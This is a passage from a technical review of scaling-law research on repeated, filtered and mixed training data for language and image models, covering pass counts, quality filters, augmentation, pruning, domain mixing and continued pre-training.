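The order in which a model sees repeated text changes the result, even when the model, the text and the number of passes stay the same. Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text in three different orders. In the first, the model went through the whole corpus before starting again. In the second, the pieces came in a new order on each pass. In the third, the model processed each piece several times in a row before moving to the next.

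Shuffling the pieces changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each piece consecutively raised it by up to 0.46, about nine times the reduction the team got by increasing the model from 127 million to 2 billion parameters on the same amount of text.

Consecutive repetition came with a much higher held-out loss, but it also nearly closed the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which developers often take as a sign that a model is not overfitting. The model had probably forgotten the earlier pieces by the end of training, so it no longer predicted its training text much better than held-out text.

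Spreading repeats over more text also helps, though much less. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same numbers of distinct and repeated tokens. In the first, half the training tokens came from a subset that the model processed twice. In the second, a third came from a smaller subset that the model processed four times, and the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher.

The type of text matters more. The team trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. All seven models improved for at least four passes. After 16 passes, the model trained on GitHub code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of the model trained on books had not risen. Models trained on lower-entropy sources, which use a few tokens very often, generally deteriorated more. The correlation between entropy and deterioration was −0.89. A compression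 measure ranked the sources in the same order.

Entropy may not be the cause, because there are only seven sources and code differs from books in many other ways. But the practical difference between sources is large. In another experiment, with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 passes over web text still gave a lower loss at every model size than one pass. Twelve passes over code gave a loss 0.16 to 0.25 higher than one pass. A developer with a mixed corpus should therefore choose the number of passes separately for each source.

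Changing how text is split into tokens can make repetition less harmful, but this is useful only when a developer has to repeat the text many times. Chai and Xiong randomly varied the splits on each pass, so the model received the same text as different token sequences. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes but raised it by 0.010 after four.

### How strictly to filter

Filtering removes poor text but also shrinks U, so a stricter filter means the model must repeat the remaining text more often. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance compared two models of 850 million parameters. One recipe repeated the best 5 percent of the corpus about 16 times, while the other repeated it about 10 times and used more of the lower-quality text. The two models performed about equally at first, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss.

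Their law, InfoLaw, predicts the result of such choices. It divides a corpus into six buckets by quality score and adds up the information a model gains from each:

I = Σ q_i × U_i × log D × [1 − e^(−λR_i/log D)]

L = 3.7373/I^0.0441

U_i is the number of unique tokens used from bucket i, R_i is the number of passes over them, and D is the total number of training tokens. The quality weight q_i falls by about 60 percent from each bucket to the next, so a fresh token from the best 5 percent is worth about two and a half fresh tokens from the next 15 percent. The rate λ increases with model size, so a larger model extracts the information in fewer passes and gains less from further ones.

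The team fitted the law to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three data blends of differing quality. They then used it to predict the results of new blends and larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. An ordinary curve relating loss to computation, fitted over the same range of model sizes, predicted too low a loss for the larger runs.

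These small errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the predicted loss changes very little with information (I). An error of 0.15 percent in the loss corresponds to an error of about 3 percent in I, and the maximum error corresponds to about 24 percent. Predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76 across 25 new blends, which is a better test of how useful the predictions are for choosing between blends. The loss is a smoothed measure of performance on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, so it is not comparable with the losses in other studies.

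Liu and colleagues used the law to search for the best blend from a source corpus of 500 billion tokens. The best 5 percent of that corpus contains 25 billion tokens, and the number of passes in the last column is calculated from that figure.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from best 5% | Share from next 15% | Share from next 20% | Passes over best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
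| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

The best filter becomes less strict as either the model or the training budget grows. A small model on a short run can rely mostly on the best text, but a large model on a long run would exhaust it and so gains more from fresh text of lower quality. The search required each bucket to supply at least as much text as the one below it. In the two blends for 1 trillion tokens, the top two buckets have almost equal shares, which puts them near that limit, so an unrestricted search might have loosened the filter further.

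A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on a blend chosen this way did better than models trained on the preset blends. The larger recipes in the table are predictions. Under InfoLaw, as under effective-data laws, extra passes can never reduce the information a model has gained, so a blend chosen with it may repeat the best text too many times when repetition becomes harmful.

Muennighoff and colleagues gave similar advice for limited data. They recommended strict filtering mainly for noisy corpora. For other corpora, they recommended keeping more of the text, adding code and repeating the combined data.

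In InfoLaw, a shift towards "diversity" means less repetition and lower average quality, so the results do not isolate the effect of diversity. Pandey isolated complexity better by using artificial languages, but these provide little evidence about the range of subjects in real text. Chai and Xiong compared natural sources of equal size, but the sources also differed in style, vocabulary and structure. A direct test would train models of several sizes on corpora with the same number of tokens, similar quality and no duplicates, and change only the range of subjects. None of these teams ran that experiment, so a developer can estimate the harm from duplicates with some confidence, but not the benefit of covering more subjects.

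## Image and image-text models

Developers of image models usually make many passes over their data, even when they have plenty of it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), an early paper on vision transformers, reports 7 or 14 passes over 300 million photographs. Training a model to match images with captions often involves up to 40 passes, according to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024). One reason is augmentation, in which the training program crops, flips, recolours or blurs a picture on each pass without changing what it shows, so the model rarely processes the same input twice.

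The training signal also differs from next-token prediction. It usually comes from one of three sources:

- Labels: the model predicts the category assigned to each image.
- Captions: in contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, the model learns to match each image with its own caption among all the captions in a batch.
- The image itself: in self-distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different view of the same image. The teacher changes during training, so the targets change too.

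Most image studies report accuracy on later tasks instead of held-out loss, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those for text.

### How far augmentation replaces new images

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan et al., 2026) tested weaker augmentation on 750,000 satellite images, keeping cropping, flipping and masking but removing colour changes, greyscale and blur. After about 133 passes over the images, average accuracy on six classification tasks was 89.1 percent, compared with 92.5 percent with full augmentation. Four times as much training raised accuracy with weaker augmentation only to 89.7 percent. Because the remaining crops and flips still varied the images, the experiment measures only part of the value of augmentation.

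Augmentation can have a larger effect outside vision. For models that predict the forces between atoms, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that 100 passes with augmentation followed the same power law as a single pass over fresh data. For photographs, augmentation cannot add objects or scenes missing from the collection, so it should only partly replace new images.

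### Vision transformers on 3 billion images

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained such models on up to 3 billion images with noisy labels from about 30,000 categories. To test a model, they froze it and fitted a simple classifier to its outputs, using ten labelled examples from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the best percentage accuracy across training lengths for models with 16-by-16-pixel patches.

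| Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| 22 million | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| 86 million | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| 303 million | 72.2 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from a hundred times as many images. The 86-million-parameter model levelled off at about 300 million images, while the largest model in the table was still improving slightly at 3 billion. Increasing model size from 86 million to 303 million parameters helped more with more data, adding 0.8 points with 30 million images and 4.7 points with 3 billion. Models with 1.0 and 1.8 billion parameters reached 84.5 and 84.9 percent on the full collection, though they used smaller patches, which also helps.

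The same results show how useful repeated images are. Zhai and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images, so the number of training steps determines the number of passes over each collection. Each row below compares two runs of equal length for the 303-million-parameter model. The larger collection supplied mostly fresh images, since even the longest run made only about 5.5 passes over it.

| Passes over 30 million images | Accuracy with 30 million images | Accuracy with 3 billion images |
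|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| 55 | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| 164 | 70.6 | 79.7 |
| 546 | 67.2 | 81.5 |

Training for four passes over the same images worked almost as well as training on new ones, which matches the result for text at a fixed computing budget. More repetition began to lower accuracy somewhere after 55 passes. The 86-million-parameter model did best at about 164 passes, and the two smallest models were still improving at 546. Chai and Xiong found the same pattern in language models, where a larger model trained on a fixed corpus does best with fewer passes.

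The image model's 55 passes far exceed the 15 that worked best for Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter language model, but the image model also had more data for its size. Each picture supplies 196 patches, so 30 million pictures come to about 19 unique patches per parameter, compared with about 8 unique tokens per parameter for the language model. The comparison is rough because a patch is not equivalent to a token, but augmentation may not explain the whole difference in passes.

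### Removing redundant images

If many images are redundant, a developer might do as well with a carefully chosen subset. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out when this should help for a simple classifier that separates two categories with a straight boundary. Examples are harder the closer they are to the boundary. With randomly chosen examples, the error is inversely proportional to their number. If the developer instead keeps only the hardest examples, and a smaller share of the pool as it grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept.

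It is better to keep hard examples when the pool is large and easy ones when it is small. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs. With millions of pictures, typical cats and dogs soon establish roughly where the boundary lies. After that, another typical cat adds almost nothing, while pictures that are hard to classify locate the boundary more precisely. With only a few hundred pictures, a set of unusual animals would leave the basic difference unclear, and the model would fit their peculiarities. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures.

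The exponential improvement needs a nearly perfect measure of difficulty. The team modelled an imperfect measure as an angle between the boundary used for scoring and the true boundary. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large pool brought no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit was 46 percent. On ImageNet, most published measures worked poorly, but the team could remove about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy by using the best one. A measure that needed less computation did about as well. It grouped similar images and treated those far from the centre of their group as hard.

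This approach saves computation more than it saves data. The exponential curve relates error to the number of images kept, and staying on it requires choosing those images from an ever larger pool, which a developer with a fixed collection doesn't have.

Later studies narrowed the claim further:

- *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example are generally unsuitable when 30 percent or less of the data remains, so they cannot beat the power law there.
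- *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) cut 50 million captioned images to 30 million, keeping more from complex groups of images. This worked better than the earlier method, but the model needed 45 passes over the subset to catch up with one trained on the full collection.
- Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, added label quality to the theory. In their simulations, discarding examples lowered the error only when data were plentiful and the labels were good. With little data, keeping everything was best.

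*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that it is better to keep hard examples when the sample is large relative to the number of inputs, and easy ones when it is small. This rule applies only once a developer has decided to discard some examples. For a small collection with no computing limit, the simulations by Dohmatob and colleagues are more relevant, and they favour keeping every example.

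Data selection can also help one task while doing little for another. *DINOv3* (2025) compares raw web images with a selection balanced across groups of similar images. Balancing raised accuracy on a species-recognition test from 70.1 to 81.3 percent but lowered one ImageNet score from 80.1 to 79.4.

### Quality groups that wear out at different rates

For captioned images, Goyal and colleagues measured how quickly data of different quality lose value. They ranked a pool of 128 million pairs by how well each image matched its caption, after hiding any text in the image. They then trained separate models on the best tenth, the second, the third and the fourth, for up to 10 passes. Their formula for the error after k passes is:

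Error = a × n_1^(b_1) × (n_2/n_1)^(b_2) × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k) + d

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

Here n_j is the number of pairs processed by the end of pass j, and a and d are constants. The exponent b is negative, and a more negative value means more useful data. The half-life τ is the number of passes it takes for the exponent to shrink by half. Each group has its own b and τ.

On the ImageNet test, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. After four passes, another pass over the best group helped less than a first pass over the fourth group, which implies a half-life of roughly 3.5 to 4.7 passes for the best group. With a half-life of 4, the formula gives the following reductions in the error above d:

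| Next step | Another pass over the best tenth | As many fresh pairs from the fourth tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Second pass | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Third pass | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Fourth pass | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Fifth pass | 2.0% | 2.2% |

This comparison treats the groups separately, but in the full law, mixing several groups of equal size lengthens every half-life in proportion to the number of groups. This is because contrastive training compares each image with the captions of other pairs, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the possible comparisons.

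The best filter therefore depends on how long the model trains. Keeping the top 10 percent of the data worked best up to 100 million pairs processed, the top 20 percent from there to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. The team predicted these changes from fits to the separate groups, without fitting anything to runs on mixtures.

In a direct test of a popular filter, which also kept about a tenth of the pool, the filtered data led the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points on average across 18 tasks at 128 million pairs processed. Past about 450 million pairs, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the unfiltered pool did better. Liu and colleagues later found a similar need to loosen the filter for text. The exact thresholds may not apply to other collections, since Goyal and colleagues don't know whether the constants hold for a pool 100 times as large.

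### Training on billions of images

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained self-distillation models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for one pass over 2 billion web images. The largest model in the earlier DINOv2 family had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). The team connected each model to the same language model and tested the pair on questions about images. Average accuracy rose steadily up to 7 billion parameters. Contrastive models trained on the same images and their captions largely stopped improving after 3 billion, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the training signal.

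When the team trained on ImageNet instead, with 300 passes over 1.28 million images, increasing the model from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters did not improve results. This fits the pattern for text, but part of the limit may come from the training recipe, which the team kept the same for every model size. Kim and colleagues had a similar result with language models until they raised the weight decay.

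More training on the 2 billion images helped some abilities longer than others. Fan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1 to 8 billion images, counting repeats, so the longest run made four passes over the data. Accuracy on questions about text and charts was still rising at 8 billion. Accuracy levelled off after 2 billion on questions that depend mainly on visual detail, and after 4 billion on general questions. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which uses a different training method, reports similar flattening between 4 and 8 billion samples for question answering and captioning.

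Such plateaus may come from the tests as much as from repetition. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion examples. At that scale, scores barely improved on many common Western-centric tests but still rose on tests of cultural diversity and of languages with little data. Filtering for quality could reduce the cultural diversity of the data, and average scores would not show this loss.

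A richer training signal can also compensate for a smaller dataset. In *MTV* (2026), a model trained on several visual tasks at once with 100 million samples consistently outperformed a CLIP model of similar size trained on 400 million. Performance on tasks involving three-dimensional geometry levelled off early, partly because many web images contain little depth. Removing such images from a 10-million-image subset considerably reduced this problem.

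Specialised collections can be much smaller. For chest X-rays, *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports a marked gain from increasing the pre-training set from 50,000 to 100,000 images, with 300 passes over each set. Increasing it to 250,000 helped further with only some training methods.

### Laws for unique and repeated images

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used 268 training runs to fit a law with separate terms for unique data and repetition. Their models had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and learned to predict text, image and audio tokens in sequence. For images alone, their law is the effective-data law for text without the discount for surplus parameters. R*, which sets how slowly repeated data lose value, is fitted separately for each kind of data. For mixtures, extra factors adjust N and U to account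 for the other data.

Returns diminished sharply after about two passes over image data. At every model size, five passes over 5 billion image tokens gave a higher loss than one pass over about 15 billion. Five passes were therefore equivalent to less than three times as much unique data, compared with 4.5 times under the published law for text. If we ignore the differing amounts of text in the two runs, R* for images would have to be below about 2.5, compared with 15 for text.

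That can be consistent with the vision transformers' gains from dozens of passes, because a further pass can still help long after it has become much worse than fresh data, as the results from Zhai and colleagues show. The training tasks also differ, since predicting image tokens one by one requires much more detail than predicting a label.

Barseghyan and colleagues found something no effective-data law allows. They trained an 86-million-parameter self-distillation model on random subsets of seven collections and compared runs that processed the same number of images, counting repeats. They scored each model with a nearest-neighbour test, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar labelled ones. Five of the collections show the range of results:

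| Collection | Full size | Images processed | Result of using a smaller subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar, satellite | 51 million | 200 million | 1.5% of the images scored 3.1 points higher |
| SATLAS, satellite | 11 million | 300 million | 6.25% scored 1.1 points higher |
| Ego4D, first-person video frames | 38 million | 400 million | 6.25% scored 1.1 points higher |
| YFCC15M, web photographs | 15 million | 400 million | 25% or more scored about the same |
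| ImageNet, photographs | 1.3 million | 400 million | About half scored 4.6 points lower |

Satellite images and video frames contain many near-repeats, so it makes sense that removing most of them does little harm, but it's harder to explain why removing them should help. With training on the full Maxar collection, accuracy fell by 1.6 points between about one pass and eight, while with the small subset it held up through hundreds of passes, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. The subset's 3.1-point advantage shrank to 0.8 when the team fitted a classifier to the model's outputs instead of using nearest neighbours. The advantage persisted for a smaller and a larger model and for a second training method. Each run used one random seed, and the team did not retune the settings for each subset.

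To allow for such cases, the team proposed a law for accuracy, where C is the number of images processed:

Accuracy = L − A/C^α − D × [log(1 + U)]^β × [log(1 + R)]^γ

Here L is the highest attainable accuracy, U is the number of distinct images processed, and the other letters are fitted constants. The team fitted the law to runs of up to 50 million images and tested it on longer ones. It predicted results on Maxar, SATLAS and Ego4D better than three laws adapted from language models. None of the laws predicted the ImageNet results well, and this one's average error there was 9.5 points, compared with 5.1 for a law that ignores repetition.

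Image generators trained on small datasets risk reproducing their training images. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) presents a law for diffusion models trained on ImageNet that relates model size and the number of training images to a measure called model information. The measure is estimated from a few trained models at each combination of model size and dataset size. It closely tracked memorisation when training sets were small and image quality when they were large. The paper used the law to predict memorisation and image quality accurately for new combinations.

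### Which findings carry over from text

The best-supported finding common to both fields is that larger models gain more from additional unique data and, on a fixed dataset, do best with fewer passes than smaller models. The finding that longer training favors looser filtering also carries over, at least to captioned images.

The value of repeated data differs between training setups. Labelled photographs could be repeated for four passes with almost no loss, while image tokens in a mixed model became less useful after two. Given the satellite results, a developer also cannot assume that more unique images will help at a fixed training length. A pilot run should therefore use the same training signal, augmentation and test as the planned model.

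The largest untested question is how much large image models trained on small collections would gain from better regularisation. None of these teams retuned weight decay for every combination of model size and number of images, or measured the limit an ensemble approaches as more models are added, as Kim and colleagues did for text. They also did not test video generators, so it is unknown whether near-identical frames count as repeated data.

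## Training on a small domain corpus together with general data

A developer with little text on a subject such as law or chemistry rarely has to train on that text alone. General text is plentiful, and a model can learn grammar, common facts and ordinary reasoning from it, so the domain corpus only has to supply what is particular to the subject. Developers combine the two in three ways:

- Mixing: domain text makes up a small share of pre-training from the start. It repeats, while the general text stays fresh.
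- Continued pre-training: the developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on domain text, usually with some general text mixed in so that the model forgets less.
- Fine-tuning: the developer trains an existing model on the domain text alone, usually for a few passes.

### What general text is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far English text can replace Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English first, then on the same Python. For each model of the second kind, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. This amount is the effective data transferred, D_T:

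D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the Python corpus. Both D_F and D_T are in characters, and N excludes the embeddings.

| Earlier training | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774. Pre-training on English is then equivalent to training on about 142 million characters of Python, or 475 times the corpus. The team's estimate from the measured curves is about 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two even within the tested range. Pre-training that also included other programming languages is equivalent to about 546 million characters.

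A larger model benefits more from the general data. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, while increasing the Python tenfold multiplies it by only 1.5, so a tenfold larger model raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold larger Python corpus. Models trained from scratch on a small Python corpus stopped improving as they grew, but models trained on English first kept improving. This result is the main reason to expect a larger model to help when domain text is scarce. The formula holds only for small corpora, up to a tenth of the Python a model would need to get within about 1 percent of its best possible loss.

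When domain text is plentiful, training on general data first can hurt performance. Models with 1 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, reached a lower loss when they started from scratch than when they had first been trained on English. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the first stage seemed to leave the parameters in a state that adapted poorly. They did little tuning of the Python stage, so better settings might avoid the problem. There is also a limit to how much general data can help. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) calls this limit the transfer gap and estimates it by extrapolating a fitted law to unlimited pre-training.

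A side experiment in the 2021 study hinted that mixing the two kinds of text early helps. The larger models trained only on English predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the English. Adding that much real Python to the English increased the effective amount of Python 4.5 times, more than the doubling expected if the two simply added up.

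### A law for one scarce source and one unlimited source

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 runs that mixed scarce text with fresh general text, using models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers or the highest-quality part of a web corpus. If a share h of D training tokens comes from a corpus of U unique domain tokens, the model makes R = hD/U passes over that corpus.

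The best number of passes over the small corpus grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5 percent for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes. A developer who uses the best share from a small run in a large one would therefore repeat the corpus far too often.

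The team's law has three steps:

1. Discount the repeated domain text with the formula for a single corpus: U' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*)).
2. Add the general text, which never repeats: D' = (1 − h)D + τU'. The constant τ is the value of a domain token relative to a general one.
3. Calculate the loss on domain text: L = E + A/D'^α + γh.

The last term, γh, is a cost that rises with the share of domain text. A second version covers models of different sizes:

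L = E + C/N^β + B·N^δ/D'^α + γh

Because δ is positive, a shortage of effective data raises the loss of a larger model more. In the experiments, larger models began to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss at every training budget, provided the share of domain text suited them.

The team tested the first version by fitting it to the first half of each run and predicting the second half. They tested the second by leaving out the largest model. The table shows the percentage of variation in loss that each law explained, weighted mostly toward runs with a lot of repetition.

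| Test | Law with discounted repeats | Similar law that counts repeats as fresh |
|---|---|---|
| German, later training | 95 | 78 |
| Mathematics, later training | 88 | 78 |
| Wikipedia and papers, later training | 80 | 72 |
| Quality-filtered web text, later training | 71 | 14 |
| German, largest model | 65 | 59 |
| Mathematics, largest model | 73 | 71 |

The law predicts the results of longer runs much better than those of larger models, for which discounting repeats barely helps. Sedova and colleagues also calculated how much training a developer would waste by using the law's predicted best share instead of the actual best share. The median waste was 26 percent of the tokens, but in the worst tenth of cases it was at least 76 percent. For the law that counts repeated tokens as new, the median was 88 percent.

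If h stays fixed, D' can only grow during training, so the formula's predicted loss never rises, but the measured losses did rise after too many passes. These tests don't isolate that weakness. The formula can help choose a share for a planned run, but it cannot predict when the run will start to overfit.

The law also extended to two scarce sources. The team used the two-source version to set the number of passes over each source separately, at 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers. This gave a lower average loss than the best blend they found in a search that kept shares proportional to corpus size.

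### Five passes or twenty

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes over the domain data was much lower. They mixed code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text with fresh web text and trained every model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which was over 100. The best number of passes was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text.

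Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the domain corpus relative to the training run. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the unique domain text equalled 2.5 to 10 percent of all training tokens, so 20 passes would fill at least half the run and leave little room for general text. In the German example above, it equalled only 0.1 to 0.5 percent. In the two-domain experiments by Sedova and colleagues, the best number of passes stayed below about 7 when the domain text equalled 10 percent of training tokens, and reached about 30 when it equalled 0.4 percent. However, Li and colleagues found almost no change in the best number between 2.5 and 10 percent.

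Both teams kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Li and colleagues also tried lowering it during training, as developers normally do, and found that the earlier they began lowering it, the fewer passes the model tolerated. Both teams' numbers may therefore be too high for an ordinary learning-rate schedule.

Domains with a lower loss tolerated more repetition; the correlation between a domain's lowest loss and its best number of passes was −0.94. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite when they repeated single sources: results deteriorated most for code and other low-entropy text. One study covered only four domains and the other only seven sources, so neither correlation can safely be applied to a new domain.

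As with a single corpus, a small pilot run is a useful guide only if its data are scaled down in proportion to the model. When they were, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size, so the pilot should slightly underestimate the best number for the larger model.

### Mixing early or fine-tuning later

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI (2026) compared mixing domain data into pre-training with using it only for fine-tuning. They pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some runs used only general text, while others drew up to 5 percent of their tokens from a domain corpus of 300 million tokens, repeating it up to about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned every model on the domain corpus until loss on held-out domain text stopped falling.

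| Domain | Reduction in loss from early mixing | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The last column compares the smaller model with one that had three times the parameters but received domain text only in fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on proofs. The team built the larger model by doubling the number of layers and kept the same training recipe, so a better-designed larger model might have kept its lead.

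On music, early mixing reduced loss more in larger models, with the greatest reduction at 3 billion parameters. Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a larger model memorises a small corpus more easily during fine-tuning. Without early mixing, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes of fine-tuning. A model that had already made 33 passes over the domain text during pre-training overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that had made none. Adding 10 or 20 percent general text during fine-tuning slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap with early mixing.

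The result changes when the corpus is much smaller. With 30 million tokens of music, mixing from the start helped in short runs but lost its advantage in long ones. Training on general text for 180 billion tokens and then adding 1 percent music for the last 20 billion, which made about 7 passes over the music, worked better. With 3 million tokens of music, the same schedule made about 67 passes, and the model still overfitted badly.

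To predict such reversals, the team modelled the training loss and the gap between training and held-out loss separately:

L = A/D^a + C + G·D^g

The first two terms are the training loss, which falls as training continues, and the last is the gap, which grows. C, G and both exponents depend on the share of domain text. Under this law, unlike the one from Sedova and colleagues, the loss can rise during a run. When fitted to runs with up to 5 percent music, it predicted that a run with 10 percent would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes over the music, which was close to what happened. It also predicted that the 2 percent run would overtake the 5 percent run at about 280 billion tokens, after about 19 and 47 passes respectively. These figures fit the 15 to 20 passes in the other study quite well, though Baek and colleagues used a declining learning rate.

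The main argument against mixing is cost, because fine-tuning an existing model avoids the expense of pre-training. The team estimates that training a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one only after the developer has used it to process about 1 trillion tokens, a volume few organisations with a small private corpus will reach.

### Domains that help one another

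General text is itself a blend, and some parts of it help a given domain more than others. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated these effects from 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They divided the training text into eight domains and changed the data term of the Chinchilla law for each benchmark:

Data term = B/D^β × Π (u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k)

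Here u_k is the share of domain k, and Π denotes the product of the factors for all domains. A positive γ_k means text from domain k makes the loss on that benchmark fall faster. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, this law explained 92 percent of the variation between models, compared with 41 percent for a law that ignores the blend. Combining code with mathematics or science helped more than their separate effects would suggest, while combining mathematics with books helped less.

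These are correlations, and some look odd. The fitted effect on programming is larger for mathematical text than for code (γ of 1.34 against 0.47), probably because the sample contains few distinct blends, since 30 of the 52 models come from one project.

Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained new models with 30 and 150 million parameters on the blends their law predicted would be best and worst for each of three tasks. The predicted best blend beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. On HumanEval, the larger model's loss was 0.72 bits per byte with the best blend, 0.87 with equal shares and 1.06 with the worst. But on instruction following, the smaller model did better with equal shares than with the predicted best blend, and on school mathematics, the larger model did worse with equal shares than with the predicted worst. The law can identify strong effects, such as the effect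 of code on programming, but it is not yet a dependable way to design a blend.

Text from another domain can help by adding training examples, or it can make the loss fall faster with each added example. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) proves for a regression model that the loss can fall faster, but only with a particular combination of data structure and relative corpus sizes. Its experiments on language models showed the same kind of speed-up.

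Code can also substitute for some ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the text with Python. Average scores on natural-language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data. A developer can therefore double a text corpus with code and train on the result for four passes, for eight times the original number of training tokens. The study tested general language tasks, so it does not show that code can replace half of a legal or medical corpus.

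### Continuing to train an existing model

Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained. They then have to decide how much general text to include, because domain text alone makes the model worse at everything else. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted an early law for this choice, using Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, six domains and up to 26 billion tokens:

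L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

The variable r is the share of domain text when the formula predicts loss on domain text, and the share of general text when it predicts loss on general text. Each loss has its own fitted constants, and ε keeps the last term finite when r is zero.

In one test, the team allowed the general loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model to rise by 3 percent during training on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text. Under the law, the recommended mix was 92.4 percent chemistry. The predicted general loss was 2.946, and the measured loss was 2.945.

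A second test limited the domain corpus to 5 billion tokens of music. The law predicted that 73 percent music would be best, and that blend had the lowest measured loss, 0.731. Nearby blends were close, with losses of 0.739 at 71 percent and 0.734 at 75 percent, so random variation probably accounts for part of the difference. Que and colleagues had plenty of text in every domain, and their law has no term for repetition, so it suits a corpus of billions of tokens better than one of a few million.

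Later laws add some of what this one leaves out:

- *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) estimates a critical share of domain text for balancing domain and general loss. It rose from 29.8 percent for a model with 460 million parameters to 34.9 percent for one with 940 million.
- *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the whole loss curve for different shares of general text, instead of only the final loss.
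- *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for how long the original model trained. For an 8.1-billion-parameter model, an example with a 2 percent limit on forgetting calls for 34 percent general text.
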